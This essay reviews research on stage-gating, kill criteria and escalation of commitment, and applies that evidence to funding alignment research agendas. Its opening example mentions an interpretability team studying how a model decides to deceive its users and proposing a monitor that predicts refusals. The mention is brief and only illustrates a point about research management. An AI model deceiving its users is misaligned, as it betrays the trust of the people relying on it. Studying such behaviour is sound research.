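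Deciding whether to stop a project that has missed its goal is harder in open-ended research than in product development. *Calculated Risk*, an MIT Sloan Management Review article on evaluating product development, contrasts development with research, where objectives are unclear and measures of success are ambiguous. For example, an interpretability team might set out to explain how a model decides to deceive its users. After two years, it might have no explanation but have found patterns of internal activity that predict when the model will refuse a request, and propose building a monitor from them. This might be an important discovery or a way to keep the team together. Gatekeepers can't tell which if they know only that the team didn't meet its first goal.

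Staging quickly loses its value if agendas that fail a review are allowed to continue. Suppose that half of them continue under a new goal that is no more promising than the old one. In the example with a £150 million payoff, the value drops from 5.0 to 1.5. If three-quarters continue, it drops to −1.4, even after counting the sound agendas that would otherwise have been stopped.

Adner and Levinthal's remedy is to restrict the project artificially, with milestones, strict deadlines and a narrow choice of markets or methods, all fixed when the funding begins. They accept that a firm that holds a team to its original goal will sometimes discard a discovery that was better than the goal. They therefore think options reasoning suits well-specified investments, such as an overseas factory, better than the development of a technology with many possible uses.

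### The replies

McGrath, Ferrier and Mendelow give the fullest reply in *Real Options as Engines of Choice and Heterogeneity*. They argue that a flexible goal adds to a project's option value, because the firm may later want to expand the project, delay it or turn it to another use instead of stopping it. They also object that abandonment criteria written at the start reflect only what the firm knew then. If the work shows that an assumption behind the criteria was false, following them would mean ignoring the most useful thing the firm has learned. They suggest that the growth of knowledge could itself be the asset on which the firm holds an option, which describes an alignment agenda better than it does most products.

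McGrath and her co-authors describe a company that planned a large, irreversible investment in Bluetooth systems for public places, assuming that millions of people would have suitable devices within three years. With McGrath's help, the team changed its plan to start in small markets where customers would pay for the existing technology. The company later added the project to an existing business unit and closed the separate venture. McGrath and her co-authors say that low initial spending made the early change of direction easier. That seems plausible, but it is one case, told by someone who advised the team, and the company still closed the venture.

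In *Real options and real tradeoffs*, a rejoinder, Adner and Levinthal (2004) object that their critics treat a strategic trade-off as a problem of implementation. They argue that better management won't let a firm both stop projects efficiently and make full use of what its teams discover, and they seem to be right. McGrath and colleagues also recommend milestones and disciplined reassessment, so the practical disagreement is mostly about whether a firm may revise its stopping criteria after work has begun. Revision can improve the criteria, but a team that is about to fail them has an obvious incentive to propose changes that would keep its project going.

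Later evidence gives Adner and Levinthal some support. Guler (2007), in *Throwing good money after bad*, examined why venture capitalists avoid ending bad investments, even though they fund companies in rounds and have a strong incentive to stop. McGrath called the research sobering for people who, like her, had said that ruthlessly shutting down projects was the key to containing risk. *Real Options Logic Revisited*, a study of product innovation, separates the habit of starting small from the habit of moving money between projects afterwards. Neither habit alone was associated with higher new-product sales. Firms did better when they had both habits or neither. This is a correlation, but it is what one would expect if a small first stake is of little use to a firm that won't act on what it learns.

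The theory still has defenders. *Deepening the real options debate*, a recent article in the *Strategic Management Journal*, argues that options models can include learning, organisational constraints and bias. A funder could, for instance, include its own reluctance to stop in the calculation, as with the reprieves above. It would then have a more realistic estimate of how much it would gain from staging, and might find that an agenda it had planned to fund in stages isn't worth starting.

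Adner and Levinthal also offer a partial solution. They doubt that a whole firm can commit to a narrow response to whatever it learns, but they think it can restrict its individual units. An alignment organisation could do the same by fixing the question and deadline for each project while leaving the agenda free to change. The interpretability team's monitor would then be a new proposal that needed its own estimate of success and had to compete with other agendas for money. The organisation would still have to decide how many failed projects are enough to end the agenda.

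## Why do failing projects survive, and do criteria written in advance help?

Setting a question and a deadline for each project helps only if somebody acts when the deadline passes. Often people instead keep investing in a course of action after the evidence has turned against it, which management researchers call escalation of commitment. Continuing a disappointing project can be rational, so a researcher who wants to show that managers are making a mistake needs a case in which stopping is clearly better.

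### The valve that should have been withdrawn

In *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997) gave senior executives a case about a new product that had done badly since its launch. Between 45% and 100% of the executives kept the product, depending on how the researchers set up the decision. The researchers also showed the same financial information to 20 academic experts, all of whom chose to drop it.

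Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin (2006), in *Stuck in the Past*, used a similar case to find out why. Their 142 participants, mostly MBA students and the rest mid-level managers, read about the fictional Quality Valve Company, which could spend $2.5 million on machinery to make a better emissions valve for trucks. An analyst's report forecast a profit. The researchers let 98 participants decide whether to launch the valve, and told them that success would probably put them on the fast track to senior management. The other 44 gave their opinions anonymously to a boss, who made the decision. These participants then worked on something else for two imaginary years.

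Everyone who went on to the second part then got similar bad news. A production fault that nobody could fix had kept the valve's market share well below the forecast, although the market had grown faster than expected. The analyst now expected the company to earn less by continuing than the guaranteed amount it would get by selling the equipment. The researchers excluded 12 participants who had rejected the launch or whose forecasts implied that they would have. Of the other 130, 68 (52%) kept the valve.

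Participants who had launched the valve themselves were more likely to keep it, which fits the common explanation that people continue in order to justify their own earlier decision. But many of those who had only given an opinion kept it too, and what best predicted the choice was how good each person still thought the valve was after the bad news. People who had started out optimistic read the new figures too favourably. They also changed their minds about which figures mattered. The analyst had told them that market share accounted for 70% of the valve's financial success and market growth for 8%. Nothing in the news altered those weights, but participants tended to give less weight to factors with disappointing results and more to factors with pleasing ones.

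Biyalogorsky and colleagues conclude that the main cause is this distorted reading, not involvement in the first decision. Their evidence for the role of distorted reading is stronger than their evidence against the role of involvement. After they allowed for people's updated beliefs, the effect of involvement was no longer statistically significant, but the estimated odds of keeping the valve were still about twice as high for those who had launched it. The sample was probably too small to determine whether involvement matters.

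Not every experiment finds escalation. Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek (1993), in *Escalation Bias*, ran seven comparisons with 365 subjects, on advertising and product design, and found little sign that people would rather reinvest in failing projects than in successful ones. But they didn't test whether managers are slow to give up a failing project, which can be true even of managers who prefer successful ones.

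### New ideas and real money

Schmidt (1996), in *Escalation of Commitment in the New Product Development Process*, took 285 business people from executive MBA programmes through three gate reviews of a failing project. All received the same performance figures. Those who had started the project themselves, and those who believed the product was highly innovative, were generally more committed to it. Commitment generally fell from one review to the next, but the extra commitment to products seen as innovative did not shrink. Schmidt and his supervisor, Roger Calantone, reported the same pattern in a 2002 article. Their earlier article, *Are Really New Product Development Projects Harder to Shut Down?*, had suggested that excitement about really new products might be part of the reason.

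Extra patience with a novel product can be sensible, because the company has more to learn about it. That reason should apply less with each review, but the effect in Schmidt's experiment did not weaken. Nearly all alignment agendas are novel, and many of their reviewers find them exciting.

Escalation also happens at real companies that use gates. *Stage-Gate Escalation* (2020) describes it at Sony Ericsson, the former mobile phone maker. Early in a project, too little was certain for anyone to show that a business case was wrong. Later, evidence was easier to get, but by then people were concentrating on finishing the phone and were reluctant to update the business case. When someone revised a business case downwards, the project got more attention from the organisation, which seems to have made managers less likely to stop it. The same three patterns appeared in data from a second company.

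Guler studied how venture capitalists decide whether to end an investment, using a qualitative study and data on American investments between 1989 and 2004. The firms became less likely to end an investment as they took part in more rounds, even though the expected returns were declining, which makes the later rounds harder to defend as rational. Guler points to politics inside the firms and to pressure from co-investors and from the limited partners, who supply the money. She also warns that safeguards against one person's bias can introduce these group pressures. McGrath thinks one might expect ordinary companies to do far worse than these professional investors.

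The second venture capital study, *Escalation of Commitment in Venture Capital Decision Making*, followed 1,060 investments in 684 European technology companies and found that domestic investors had a high tendency to escalate. Guler's companion paper, *An Empirical Examination of Management of Real Options* (2007), found that a venture capital firm's experience and its distance from the company helped explain how it handled unsuccessful investments, but not successful ones. She infers that signs of failure are harder to interpret than signs of progress, which is a good reason to decide what would count as failure before any signs of it appear.

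### Rules and fresh eyes

The 1997 experiments also tested five ways of getting executives to stop. Giving them better information had little effect, as did asking them to commit at launch to a stopping rule of their own, which some then ignored. Committing executives to a rule set for them worked better, and bringing in a new person to make the second decision worked slightly better still. Neither of these two methods reduced escalation to the level of the study's control group, in which 27 of 41 participants stopped the product.

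A rule can also make matters worse. Liang (2021), in *The goal is attainable*, gave the valve case to 128 MBA students and told some of them that the valve's market share had to be at least 25%. It had reached 25.25% after one year and slipped to 23.75% after two. In a second study, with 129 students, the minimum was 10%, and the share fell from 11% to 9.5%. The table gives the percentage of students who kept the valve:

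| | With a rule | Without a rule |
|---|---|---|
| First study, students who had launched the valve | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| First study, new decision makers | 68.8% | 35.5% |
| Second study, students who had launched the valve | 65% | 60% |
| Second study, new decision makers | 56% | 25% |

New decision makers were much more willing to stop the project, but only when they had no rule. Liang attributes this to the minimum becoming a target. A market share of 23.75% looks poor compared with the company's original hopes but quite good compared with a minimum of 25%, and people try harder when a goal seems close. In the second study, Liang told the students with the rule that the project should end if the share fell below the minimum, but most of them continued it anyway.

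Both studies were about near misses, so they don't show that a rule backfires when a product falls far short. But near misses may be common, because a team that knows the threshold will aim for it.

New decision makers have other weaknesses. They may already have an opinion of the project, and in a small research field it would be hard to find a qualified reviewer who had none. They may also feel bound by what a predecessor began. *Vicarious entrapment* (Gunia, Sivanathan and Galinsky, 2009) gives the example of Lyndon Johnson, who inherited John Kennedy's commitment of 16,000 troops to Vietnam and had increased it to 537,000 by late in his administration. According to Biyalogorsky and colleagues, changing the decision maker in commercial lending reduced escalation but did not eliminate it.

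Sometimes the original decision maker is the better choice. Boulding, Guha and Staelin (2017), in *Do We Really Need to Change the Decision Maker?*, presented the first decision as a real option. People who saw it that way judged later bad news about the key event to be more negative and more important, and they escalated less. With the valve, by contrast, people gave disappointing results less weight. The 2017 result suggests that a manager who approves a project as a bet on one named event will take that event more seriously when it goes wrong.

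It is uncertain how far any of this applies to research that lasts for years. Liang's students needed about half an hour for the task. They had no colleagues whose jobs depended on the valve, and an analyst had already done the arithmetic for them. A researcher who has spent four years on an agenda probably has stronger reasons to misread bad news, and nobody can give her a reliable estimate of what the agenda is worth. She may also know something the reviewers don't.

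The larger problem is that the valve was always a failure, so a manager who stopped every project would have got a perfect score. The experiments therefore measure only false passes. They can't show how often a rule would cause a false kill, which may be the worse mistake.

### What a kill criterion has to contain

In *Quit* (2022), Annie Duke, a former professional poker player who writes about decision-making, recommends putting kill criteria in terms of "states and dates". The person making the commitment names a state of affairs and a date, and agrees to quit if the project has not reached that state by then. The experiments suggest adding who will decide and what will happen next. For the quiet kettle, the full version might be:

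*If no prototype boils a litre of water at under 60 decibels with parts costing less than £15 by 30 September, the head of finance will end the project, and its engineers will start work on the coffee grinder.*

The state has to be something a person outside the team can observe. If the criterion were "good progress on noise", an optimistic team could interpret its results the way the valve managers interpreted theirs. Naming the measure in advance also makes it harder to decide in September that noise was never very important. Given Liang's results, the criterion should also specify that 61 decibels counts as a failure.

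Without a date, the team can always ask for a little longer. None of these experiments compared different dates, so the evidence for choosing one comes mainly from cases like Sony Ericsson. The date should be late enough for there to be evidence about the project, but early enough that people are not yet focused on finishing it.

One named person who did not launch the project and does not already believe in it should decide whether it continues. The evidence is strongest on this point, though far from conclusive. Guler's study of venture capitalists shows how colleagues and partners can press one another to continue, so a committee may be no safer. The named person also needs control of the budget and should approve the criterion before the work starts. If the team writes its own criterion, the 1997 results give little reason to expect the team to follow it.

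A stated consequence is meant to make continuing harder than stopping. Liang's second group had a sentence saying that the project should end, but they could ignore it without penalty. If the kettle's money runs out on 30 September and its engineers have another job waiting, anyone who wants to continue has to ask for the money and the engineers back. The head of finance can also look at the grinder and see what the company gives up by continuing, and Liang cites research suggesting that awareness of alternatives reduces escalation. No experiment described here tested an automatic cut-off, so this is an inference from how weaker rules failed.

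Few teams seem to write kill criteria in advance. Liang mentions a 2014 study of escalation in which no team reported using a stopping rule.

### Doing the hardest part first

A kill criterion is of little use if the team can put off the test that would trigger it. X, Alphabet's laboratory for speculative technology, tries to prevent this by having teams attempt the hardest part of a project first. Astro Teller, its longtime head, explains the idea with the example of a monkey that has to recite Shakespeare while standing on a pedestal. Building the pedestal first gives the team something to show the boss, but everyone already knows it can be done, and the pedestal is worthless if nobody can train the monkey.

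The economic case for this order is Roberts and Weitzman's argument for starting with the stages that yield the most information per pound. Escalation provides a psychological reason too. Each finished pedestal makes the project look closer to completion, and people become keener to continue as completion approaches. A team that starts with the monkey gets any bad news before it has built much to be attached to.

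The hardest part of a project is sometimes the cost rather than the science. In 2016, X ended Foghorn, a project to make fuel from seawater. The chemistry worked, but the team could not see how to make the fuel cheaply enough to compete with petrol within five years. This is X's own account of its methods, and nobody has compared its record with that of a similar laboratory that doesn't tackle the hardest part first.

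In an interpretability agenda, the pedestal might be a polished tool for browsing a network's internal activity, and the monkey might be an explanation that correctly predicts what the model will do in a situation nobody has tried. A team could spend a productive year on the tool without learning whether such explanations are possible. But sometimes the team can test the hardest part only through a proxy task.

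### When the reason for a rule disappears

McGrath and colleagues object that a criterion reflects only what the firm knew at the start. In the kettle example, a fixed rule could stop the project for a reason that no longer matters. Suppose the company chose the £15 limit because it expected to sell the kettle for £40, but new interviews in June show that buyers would pay £80. If the best prototype costs £17 in September, the rule would end a project that the company should continue.

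Dates can mislead in a similar way. *Get fat fast* examines projects whose workload people usually underestimate at the start, and whether Stage-Gate leads companies to discard some that would have succeeded. A team with a small early budget may fall behind schedule because the plan was unrealistic, and managers may mistake the delay for a sign that the idea is bad. Exploratory research is especially prone to this mistake because nobody has done the work before, so any schedule is partly a guess.

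One partial remedy is to write the reason for each limit next to it. If the criterion reads "£15, because we expect to sell at £40", the head of finance can see in June that the reason no longer holds and set a new limit before anyone knows what the prototype will cost. A request to change the limit in late September, when the prototype is known to cost £17, deserves much more suspicion, and she should accept it only if someone outside the team has confirmed the new selling price.

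## Does gating help or hurt innovation?

The valve experiments tested whether people would stop a product that had already failed. Companies adopt gates in the broader hope of getting more and better new products from the same budget. Most of the figures they will hear come from benchmarking surveys, in which researchers sort companies by performance and look for practices that the best ones share.

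Stage-Gate International says that top performers succeed with 63% to 78% of their new products and poor performers with 24%, and presents the gap as a reason to adopt a process like its own. But the companies are grouped by how well they do, so the gap would be just as wide if gates had no effect.

Surveys that compare firms' practices with their performance address the question more directly. But the same managers usually report both, and a manager whose product sold well will probably remember the gate reviews as rigorous. A profitable company can also more easily pay for market studies and senior staff time, so good results may produce good gates as easily as the reverse. Cooper and Kleinschmidt's early results came from leading firms that had chosen to adopt the process, a sample that would leave out firms that tried it and gave up.

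A success rate is also a poor measure of innovation. If a kettle maker's gatekeepers reject everything except new colours for existing models, nearly every launch will succeed, but the company will have stopped innovating. Trott and colleagues, who criticise the method, accept that earlier research links it to more successful products and faster development, and they mention better communication within teams as a reason. But development time has the same weakness as success rate, because a company can also get faster by choosing easier products.

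In *Best Practices in the Idea-to-Launch*, Cooper and Edgett regret "a lack of hard evidence" about which form of governance works best and what effect, if any, it has. Their own survey could not provide that evidence because it relied on self-rated performance.

### Strict criteria and novel products

In *Stage-Gate Controls, Learning Failure, and Adverse Effect on Novel New Products*, Sethi and Iqbal (2008) surveyed 120 projects that had all used Stage-Gate, so they were comparing strict gates with looser ones, not with having no gates. Projects became less flexible when gatekeepers repeatedly applied objective criteria and enforced them strictly. Inflexible projects more often failed to learn, especially in firms whose technology was changing fast, and novel products did worse in the market when their teams failed to learn.

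This could happen to the quiet kettle. Suppose the first home trials show that people hardly notice the sound of boiling but hate the loud click when the kettle switches off. A team that has to show at the next gate that the kettle runs below 60 decibels will keep working on the boiling, because the reviewers won't ask about the click.

Sethi and Iqbal also tested whether the conditional go softens a strict gate. It did not reduce the harm in their sample.

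A sample of 120 is small for an argument with so many steps. A survey also can't establish which came first, so gatekeepers may have become stricter with projects that were already in trouble. The finding is still worrying because it concerns novel products, and most alignment research is at least as novel as anything in the sample.

Cooper's response to this kind of criticism is that Stage-Gate is neither linear nor rigid, and that people who think it is have misunderstood it. According to Trott and colleagues, he believes a company should adapt the process to the project, skip stages it doesn't need and return to earlier ones when necessary. *Modified stage-gate(r) regimes in new product development*, a survey of 72 engineering managers in the car industry, offers some support for this. Firms that had modified their process did so to make it more efficient, and they did not give up a significant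 amount of new technology in their products.

The reply doesn't fully answer Sethi and Iqbal's finding, though, because they measured strict enforcement of objective criteria, which is hard to call a misuse. Such enforcement closely resembles the "gates with teeth" that Cooper recommended in the same year, and the specific go/kill criteria that Cooper and Edgett later found to be common among the best-performing businesses. The two results could both be true if strict criteria suit familiar products and harm novel ones. Cooper has since moved some way towards his critics. In August 2026, Cooper and Zhao criticised the systems themselves as well as their careless use, writing that many companies still govern innovation with decision systems "designed for a slower world".

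Looser control can also lead to failure. In *Between flexibility and discipline in new product development* (2019), Robey, Hellman and colleagues interviewed two teams whose products had won awards and two whose products had failed, all in the same setting. All four teams had a lot of freedom. One of the successful teams had the expertise to redefine its product completely mid-project. One of the unsuccessful teams used its freedom to concentrate on technical problems and lost sight of whether the product could sell. The other did not define a market and developed its product with a single customer, whose situation turned out to be unusual.

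Robey and colleagues conclude that experienced teams gain more from flexibility and inexperienced teams more from structure. They admit that their four cases only suggest this and cannot test it. The team that was absorbed in technical problems is a useful warning for research organisations, where nearly everyone finds the technical problems more interesting than who will use the answer.

### Patents, paint and photography

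*Process Management and Technological Innovation* (Benner and Tushman, 2002) covers a longer period but a different kind of control: ISO 9000, a quality standard that requires a firm to document its routines and follow them. The study compared 20 years of patents from paint and photography firms with the firms' ISO 9000 certifications. In both industries, firms with more process management produced more patents that built on the firm's existing knowledge, and these made up a larger share of their patents.

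So the exploratory share fell, though the firms may not have explored less in absolute terms, because the familiar patents had increased. *Dynamic or static capabilities?*, a later study of photography, gives more reason for concern. It found that greater use of process management dampened firms' response to the industry's move from film chemistry to digital technology over a decade. *Exploitation, exploration, and process management*, a theoretical article by Benner and Tushman (2003), goes further and calls process management "fundamentally inconsistent with all but incremental innovation and change".

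The patent evidence is a warning about templates and checklists, but it has little bearing on whether a firm should stop projects. An ISO 9000 certificate mainly shows that a firm has standardised how people work, as a company using Stage-Gate also does when it fixes a menu of deliverables and a scorecard. A firm can hold the certificate for decades without ever killing a project. An organisation that adopted the paperwork of gates but never stopped anything would probably suffer the harm from standardisation without getting the benefit of stopping projects.

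### Firms that stop some of what they start

Economists have studied stopping projects more directly with national innovation surveys, which ask large numbers of firms about their projects and their sales of new products. For their 2011 working paper, *Resource Allocation Flexibility for Innovation Performance*, Klingebiel and Rammer used survey answers from 1,484 German firms on how many innovation projects they pursued from 2006 to 2008 and whether they discontinued any. About 36% had discontinued at least one. Klingebiel and Rammer compared the firms' sales of new products in 2008, controlling for size, age, industry, research activity and staff education.

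Firms that had stopped at least one project sold very roughly a third more new products (an estimated difference of 0.285 on a logarithmic scale). For products new to the whole market, the estimated difference was 0.715, which would mean about double, but this is only a rough guide because more than half of the firms had no such sales.

Klingebiel and Rammer also found that running many projects mattered more than spending a lot on each one, especially for firms that stopped some of their projects. The link between the number of projects and sales of new-to-market products was about six times as strong among these firms as among firms that finished everything (coefficients of 4.06 and 0.65). The published version, *Resource Allocation Strategy for Innovation Portfolio Management* (Klingebiel and Rammer, 2014), reports that firms trying to make relatively novel products benefited most from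 starting many projects and stopping some.

Klingebiel and Rammer say their findings conflict with Sethi and Iqbal's. Both findings can be true, because Sethi and Iqbal studied single projects, while Klingebiel and Rammer studied whole firms. Strict reviews might make each surviving project a little worse but free money that makes the firm as a whole better off. The German survey also recorded only whether a firm had stopped a project, not how it decided, so it treats a managing director's informal cancellation the same as one made through a formal review with gates and a scorecard.

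One objection is that a firm with more projects is more likely to have dropped at least one. The firms that stopped something averaged about 26 projects, compared with 10 for the others, and had nearly four times the sales. Klingebiel and Rammer repeated the comparison, counting a firm as selective only if it had cut its portfolio by more than a threshold such as 20%, and the selective firms still gained more from running many projects. A more serious gap is that they could not control for the quality of a firm's ideas. A firm with plenty of good ideas can easily drop the weak ones and will sell more new products anyway.

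*Real Options Logic Revisited* (Klingebiel and Adner, 2015) also tested funding in instalments, which on its own was associated with higher new-product sales. After controlling for this and for the combination of starting small and reallocating money later, Klingebiel and Adner found that firms following the full logic of real options did no better than firms that allocated money in other ways.

### Do radical projects gain as much?

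The most direct evidence against gating radical work comes from the same country. In *Staging innovation projects*, Andries and Hünermund (2014) tested whether a firm's innovation spending added more to its sales of new products when the firm funded its projects in stages. It did for firms that wanted incremental or continuous innovations, but staging made no difference for firms with radical ambitions.

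Staging helped firms with financial resources to spare but not firms that were short of them. Hünermund (2014), in *Managing Innovation*, a plain-language account of the work, explains that firms with below-median credit ratings tended to quit too soon. Under pressure to save, they stopped projects before anyone could assess the chance of success. No scorecard would reveal this kind of false kill, because the firm never sees what it would have learned in the next stage.

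In *Firm-level effects of staged investments in innovation*, Andries and Hünermund (2020) analysed 2,790 German firms and found that staging led to more new projects, and also more abandoned ones, in well-funded firms than in constrained ones. In 2014 they had credited well-funded firms with the patience to wait for information, but by 2020 they thought these firms were overoptimistic and gave their managers too much discretion. Counts of projects started and abandoned can't show which explanation is right, because a firm that explores widely and a firm that wastes money would both have high counts.

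Japanese evidence is more favourable to gates. Haneda, Kurihara and Ono (2022), in *The Effect of Staged Project Management on Product Innovation*, surveyed firms in early 2020 and analysed up to 557 of them. Over three years, 55% had introduced a new product. Firms that managed research projects in stages were 23 percentage points more likely to have done so than other firms, and the result was nearly the same when the researchers matched firms with similar characteristics. Firms with more stages, and with shorter ones, were also more likely to have introduced something new.

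Haneda and colleagues then compared the roughly 295 firms that used stages. Firms that set milestones, meaning interim targets for deciding whether a project should continue, were no more or less innovative than firms that didn't, and the weight they gave milestones made no difference either. But firms that told their researchers the results of interim reviews were 17 percentage points more likely to have introduced a new product. Comments from outside the research department, such as from a business unit or headquarters, were particularly useful early in a project.

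The firms with milestones were no more likely to have stopped a project than the firms without them, so their milestones were probably not functioning as kill criteria, and the result doesn't show that kill criteria are useless. It does suggest that part of the benefit of a gate comes from having somebody outside the team review the work and give an opinion. An organisation could get that part without threatening to stop anything.

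An earlier Japanese study, *Determinants of Staged Project Management and Success in Innovation* (Haneda and Ikeda, 2019), also found that staging was associated with better results for both incremental and radical products. But its measure of staging is weak. Haneda and Ikeda inferred that a firm used stages if it had abandoned a project or had one still running, which would include a firm whose only project was late.

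The table shows how these studies differ on novelty. Klingebiel and Rammer's figures are on a logarithmic scale of sales, and the others are changes in the chance of introducing a product.

| Study | What the researchers counted as staging or stopping | Less novel products | More novel products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klingebiel and Rammer | The firm stopped at least one project | 0.56 higher | 0.72 higher |
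| Andries and Hünermund | The firm funded projects in stages | Spending added more to sales | No difference |
| Haneda and colleagues | The firm managed projects in stages | More likely | More likely, by a similar amount |
| Haneda and colleagues | The firm gave feedback after interim reviews | 15 points more likely | 28 points more likely |
| Haneda and Ikeda | The firm had an abandoned or unfinished project | Higher sales | Higher sales |

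Andries and Hünermund are outnumbered, but that doesn't settle the question. They measured how much firms earned from new products relative to what they spent, whereas Haneda and colleagues counted a firm as innovative if it had introduced one product that was new to the market, even if nobody bought it. Staging might help firms launch novel products without helping them develop products that are both novel and valuable. None of these researchers could assign gates to firms at random, so well-managed firms may simply be more likely both to use stages and to innovate.

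### What the threat of being stopped does to researchers

These comparisons can't show what researchers would have attempted without gates. A researcher who expects a review in a year may choose a project that will look good by then, and the organisation won't know what she would otherwise have proposed.

*Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) gives the standard model of this problem. A researcher works for two periods. In each, she can use a conventional method, which succeeds with a known probability p, or a new method, whose probability of success is unknown. The new method's expected probability of success is initially q, which is lower than p, but if it works once, the estimate rises to r, which is higher than p. Exploring means trying the new method first, then keeping it if it works and returning to the conventional one if it fails.

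If each success is worth 1 and each failure nothing, exploring is worth

q + qr + (1 − q)p

over the two periods, and using the conventional method twice is worth 2p. Exploring is therefore the better plan when

q ≥ p ÷ (1 + r − p)

Suppose the conventional method works half the time, and one success with the new method would raise its estimated chance of success to 80%. The new method is then worth trying if its initial chance is at least 38%. This threshold is below 50% because in the second period the researcher can use what she learned in the first.

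Now suppose the researcher earns a fixed share of each success, and her employer will stop the work if the first period ends in failure. Using the conventional method is now worth p + p², or 0.75, and exploring is worth q + qr, or 1.8q. She will explore only if the new method has at least a 42% chance of success. If the chance is 40%, the organisation would want her to try it, but she would sensibly refuse, because after a failure she would no longer have a second period in which to go back to the old method.

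These figures assume the researcher always works, but in Manso's full model she can also do nothing and save herself the effort. A threat of termination discourages this but also pushes her towards conventional work, so it can either increase or reduce exploration. The pay scheme that best encourages exploration tolerates or even rewards early failure and pays well for later success. Someone who fails first and succeeds later earns more than someone who succeeds first and fails later. Manso also finds that prompt feedback is essential for exploration but unimportant for conventional work, which fits the Japanese result that feedback mattered most for products new to the market.

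### Selling lemonade under threat

Ederer and Manso (2013), in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, tested these ideas in laboratory experiments with 379 subjects at Harvard Business School. In the main experiment, each subject ran a computerised lemonade stand for 20 periods, choosing the stand's location and the lemonade's price, colour, sugar content and lemon content from more than six million combinations. In a letter to the subjects, the previous manager recommended selling expensive, sour, green lemonade in the business district, and said he had never tried anywhere else.

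His advice was decent but not the best available. The highest profits came from selling cheap, sweet, pink lemonade near the school. A subject who moved there had to change at least two other things before she earned as much as the old manager, so exploring usually meant losing money for a while. Ederer and Manso varied how they paid people:

| Pay | Would low early profits end the experiment? | Subjects who finished at the best location |
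|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | No | 60% |
| Half of all profits | No | 40% |
| Half of profits from the last ten periods | No | 80% |
| Half of profits from the last ten periods | Yes | 45% |
| Half of profits from the last ten periods, plus compensation if stopped | Yes | 65% |

Subjects on ordinary performance pay did worst. In the first ten periods, they chose the original location half the time, compared with a fifth of the time for subjects whose early profits didn't count. Subjects on a fixed wage explored a lot but carelessly. Only 55% of them kept proper records of what they had tried, compared with 82% of those who would later earn a share of the profits.

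The threat of an early end cut the share of subjects who found the best location from 80% to 45%. Compensation brought it back to 65% under the same stopping rule. Much of the damage seems to have come from what subjects personally stood to lose if they were stopped. A company can reduce that loss without weakening its gates, for instance by guaranteeing the kettle's engineers places on the coffee grinder team. A researcher on a fixed-term grant at a small nonprofit may lose her job when her agenda ends, so the same gate would probably make her more cautious than a researcher at a large AI developer.

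The rule in the experiment also used the wrong measure for exploratory work. It stopped people for low profits in the first ten periods, when low profits were the normal result of exploring. A rule based on whether the subject had learned anything about a new location might have encouraged exploration. Ederer and Manso didn't test such a rule, and a real team, unlike subjects in a one-hour experiment, would have months to work out how to satisfy it.

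### Scientists with longer horizons

The best-known evidence from real science comes from Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, who compared biomedical scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private American funder, with similar scientists funded by the US National Institutes of Health. Manso summarises the result as showing that tolerating early failure and judging results over a long period encourage creative research.

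The Howard Hughes study is closer to alignment research than any study of new products, because the output was knowledge, but it is harder to interpret than the lemonade experiment. Howard Hughes chooses its investigators, and they might have done well on any grant, although comparing them with similar scientists reduces this problem. Ederer and Manso say that field studies in general, including this one, either show only correlations or leave doubt about whether the incentives varied independently of other factors.

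Manso cites other field evidence that supports the same conclusion. Seru found that managers in conglomerates were more reluctant to invest in novel projects because headquarters might move their resources elsewhere. Tian and Wang found that companies were significantly more innovative if their venture capital investors tolerated failure. This last finding is in some tension with Guler's evidence of escalation among venture capitalists, although tolerant and escalating investors look much the same from the outside.

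### Why a funder wants to be able to stop

Tolerating failure costs money, and funders take this into account when deciding which projects to start. In *Innovation and the Financial Guillotine*, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf argue that a funder unable to stop projects will refuse to start risky ones. Its researchers may explore more boldly, but it will fund fewer bold ideas.

The three-stage alignment agenda priced earlier is an example, because it was worth starting only if the funder could stop it at the gates. Haneda and Ikeda report a similar argument by Kerr and co-authors, that organisations start more experimental projects when they can end them if interim results are bad.

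Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf's point is about what the funder starts, and Manso's is about what the researcher attempts afterwards, so both effects can occur at once. For a rough comparison using the example, suppose the gates make the team cautious, so it pursues a safer version of its idea with the same chance of success but a smaller payoff. The agenda would still be worth starting unless the payoff fell by more than half, from £150 million to below about £71 million.

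If the payoff is ten times larger, stopping after either failed review is worse than having no gates, even before counting any effect on the researchers. The guillotine argument is therefore strongest for ideas that are only just worth trying and for funders with little money. A rich funder with a few exceptional candidates can afford to be patient. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute is roughly in this position.

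The survey evidence fits the argument loosely. German firms that stopped some projects gained more from starting many, and in well-funded firms staging was associated with both more starts and more stops. But none of these surveys recorded a firm declining a risky project because the firm would be unable to stop it later. Such refusals are even harder to detect than the proposals that cautious researchers never write.

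### Which kinds of work gain from gates

The case for gates is strongest for incremental products in firms with money to spare. Andries and Hünermund found a benefit there, none of the evidence of harm applies strongly, and the firm can usually say in advance what a good result would be. Even there, the evidence is a handful of consistent correlations and doesn't demonstrate an effect.

Stopping a novel project is different from holding it to fixed criteria. Most of the firm-level evidence supports starting many projects, funding them in stages and dropping some. Sethi and Iqbal's evidence is against repeatedly judging a novel project by strict criteria that don't change when the team learns something. A company could follow both findings by stopping a fair number of projects while asking each team what it has learned, and making sure that nobody's career ends with a project. Adner and Levinthal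 would object that such a company will find it hard to stop anything. Surveys of firms that did stop projects can't settle this objection, because it is about whether managers will act.

Very little of this evidence covers research whose output is knowledge. The firm studies count sales, launches or projects, and an interpretability agenda has no sales. Haneda and colleagues also note that their definition of a research project may exclude basic research, which often has no goal to reach by a particular date. Manso's argument probably applies to such research, since it depends only on researchers caring about what happens to them after a failure, but the German sales figures may not.

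Hünermund thinks that when innovations are too radical, it is impossible to set subgoals and rigid criteria for abandonment. He may well be right about a whole alignment agenda, because nobody can say in advance what two years of work on a network's reasoning ought to reveal. His argument is less convincing for a single project within an agenda. A team that plans to spend three months testing whether its explanations predict a model's behaviour can say beforehand how many predictions it expects to get right, and how few would make it give up the method.

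## How have companies and agencies gated research whose output is knowledge?

In the 1990s, some companies began to gate research by adding stages before their existing product process. *Gate System Focuses Industrial Basic Research* (Cohen et al., 1998) describes how Exxon's research and engineering company, where some business opportunities depended on science that nobody had done yet, added two early stages, A and B, for basic research. The work in these stages gives the gatekeepers a first assessment of the project on nine dimensions, which they reassess in more depth at each later gate. The gatekeepers are managers from each part of the business that would have to help bring the result to market, so potential users of the science judge it from the start. Exxon's first experience with the system suggested that it had to be flexible, involve the businesses and connect to research planning.

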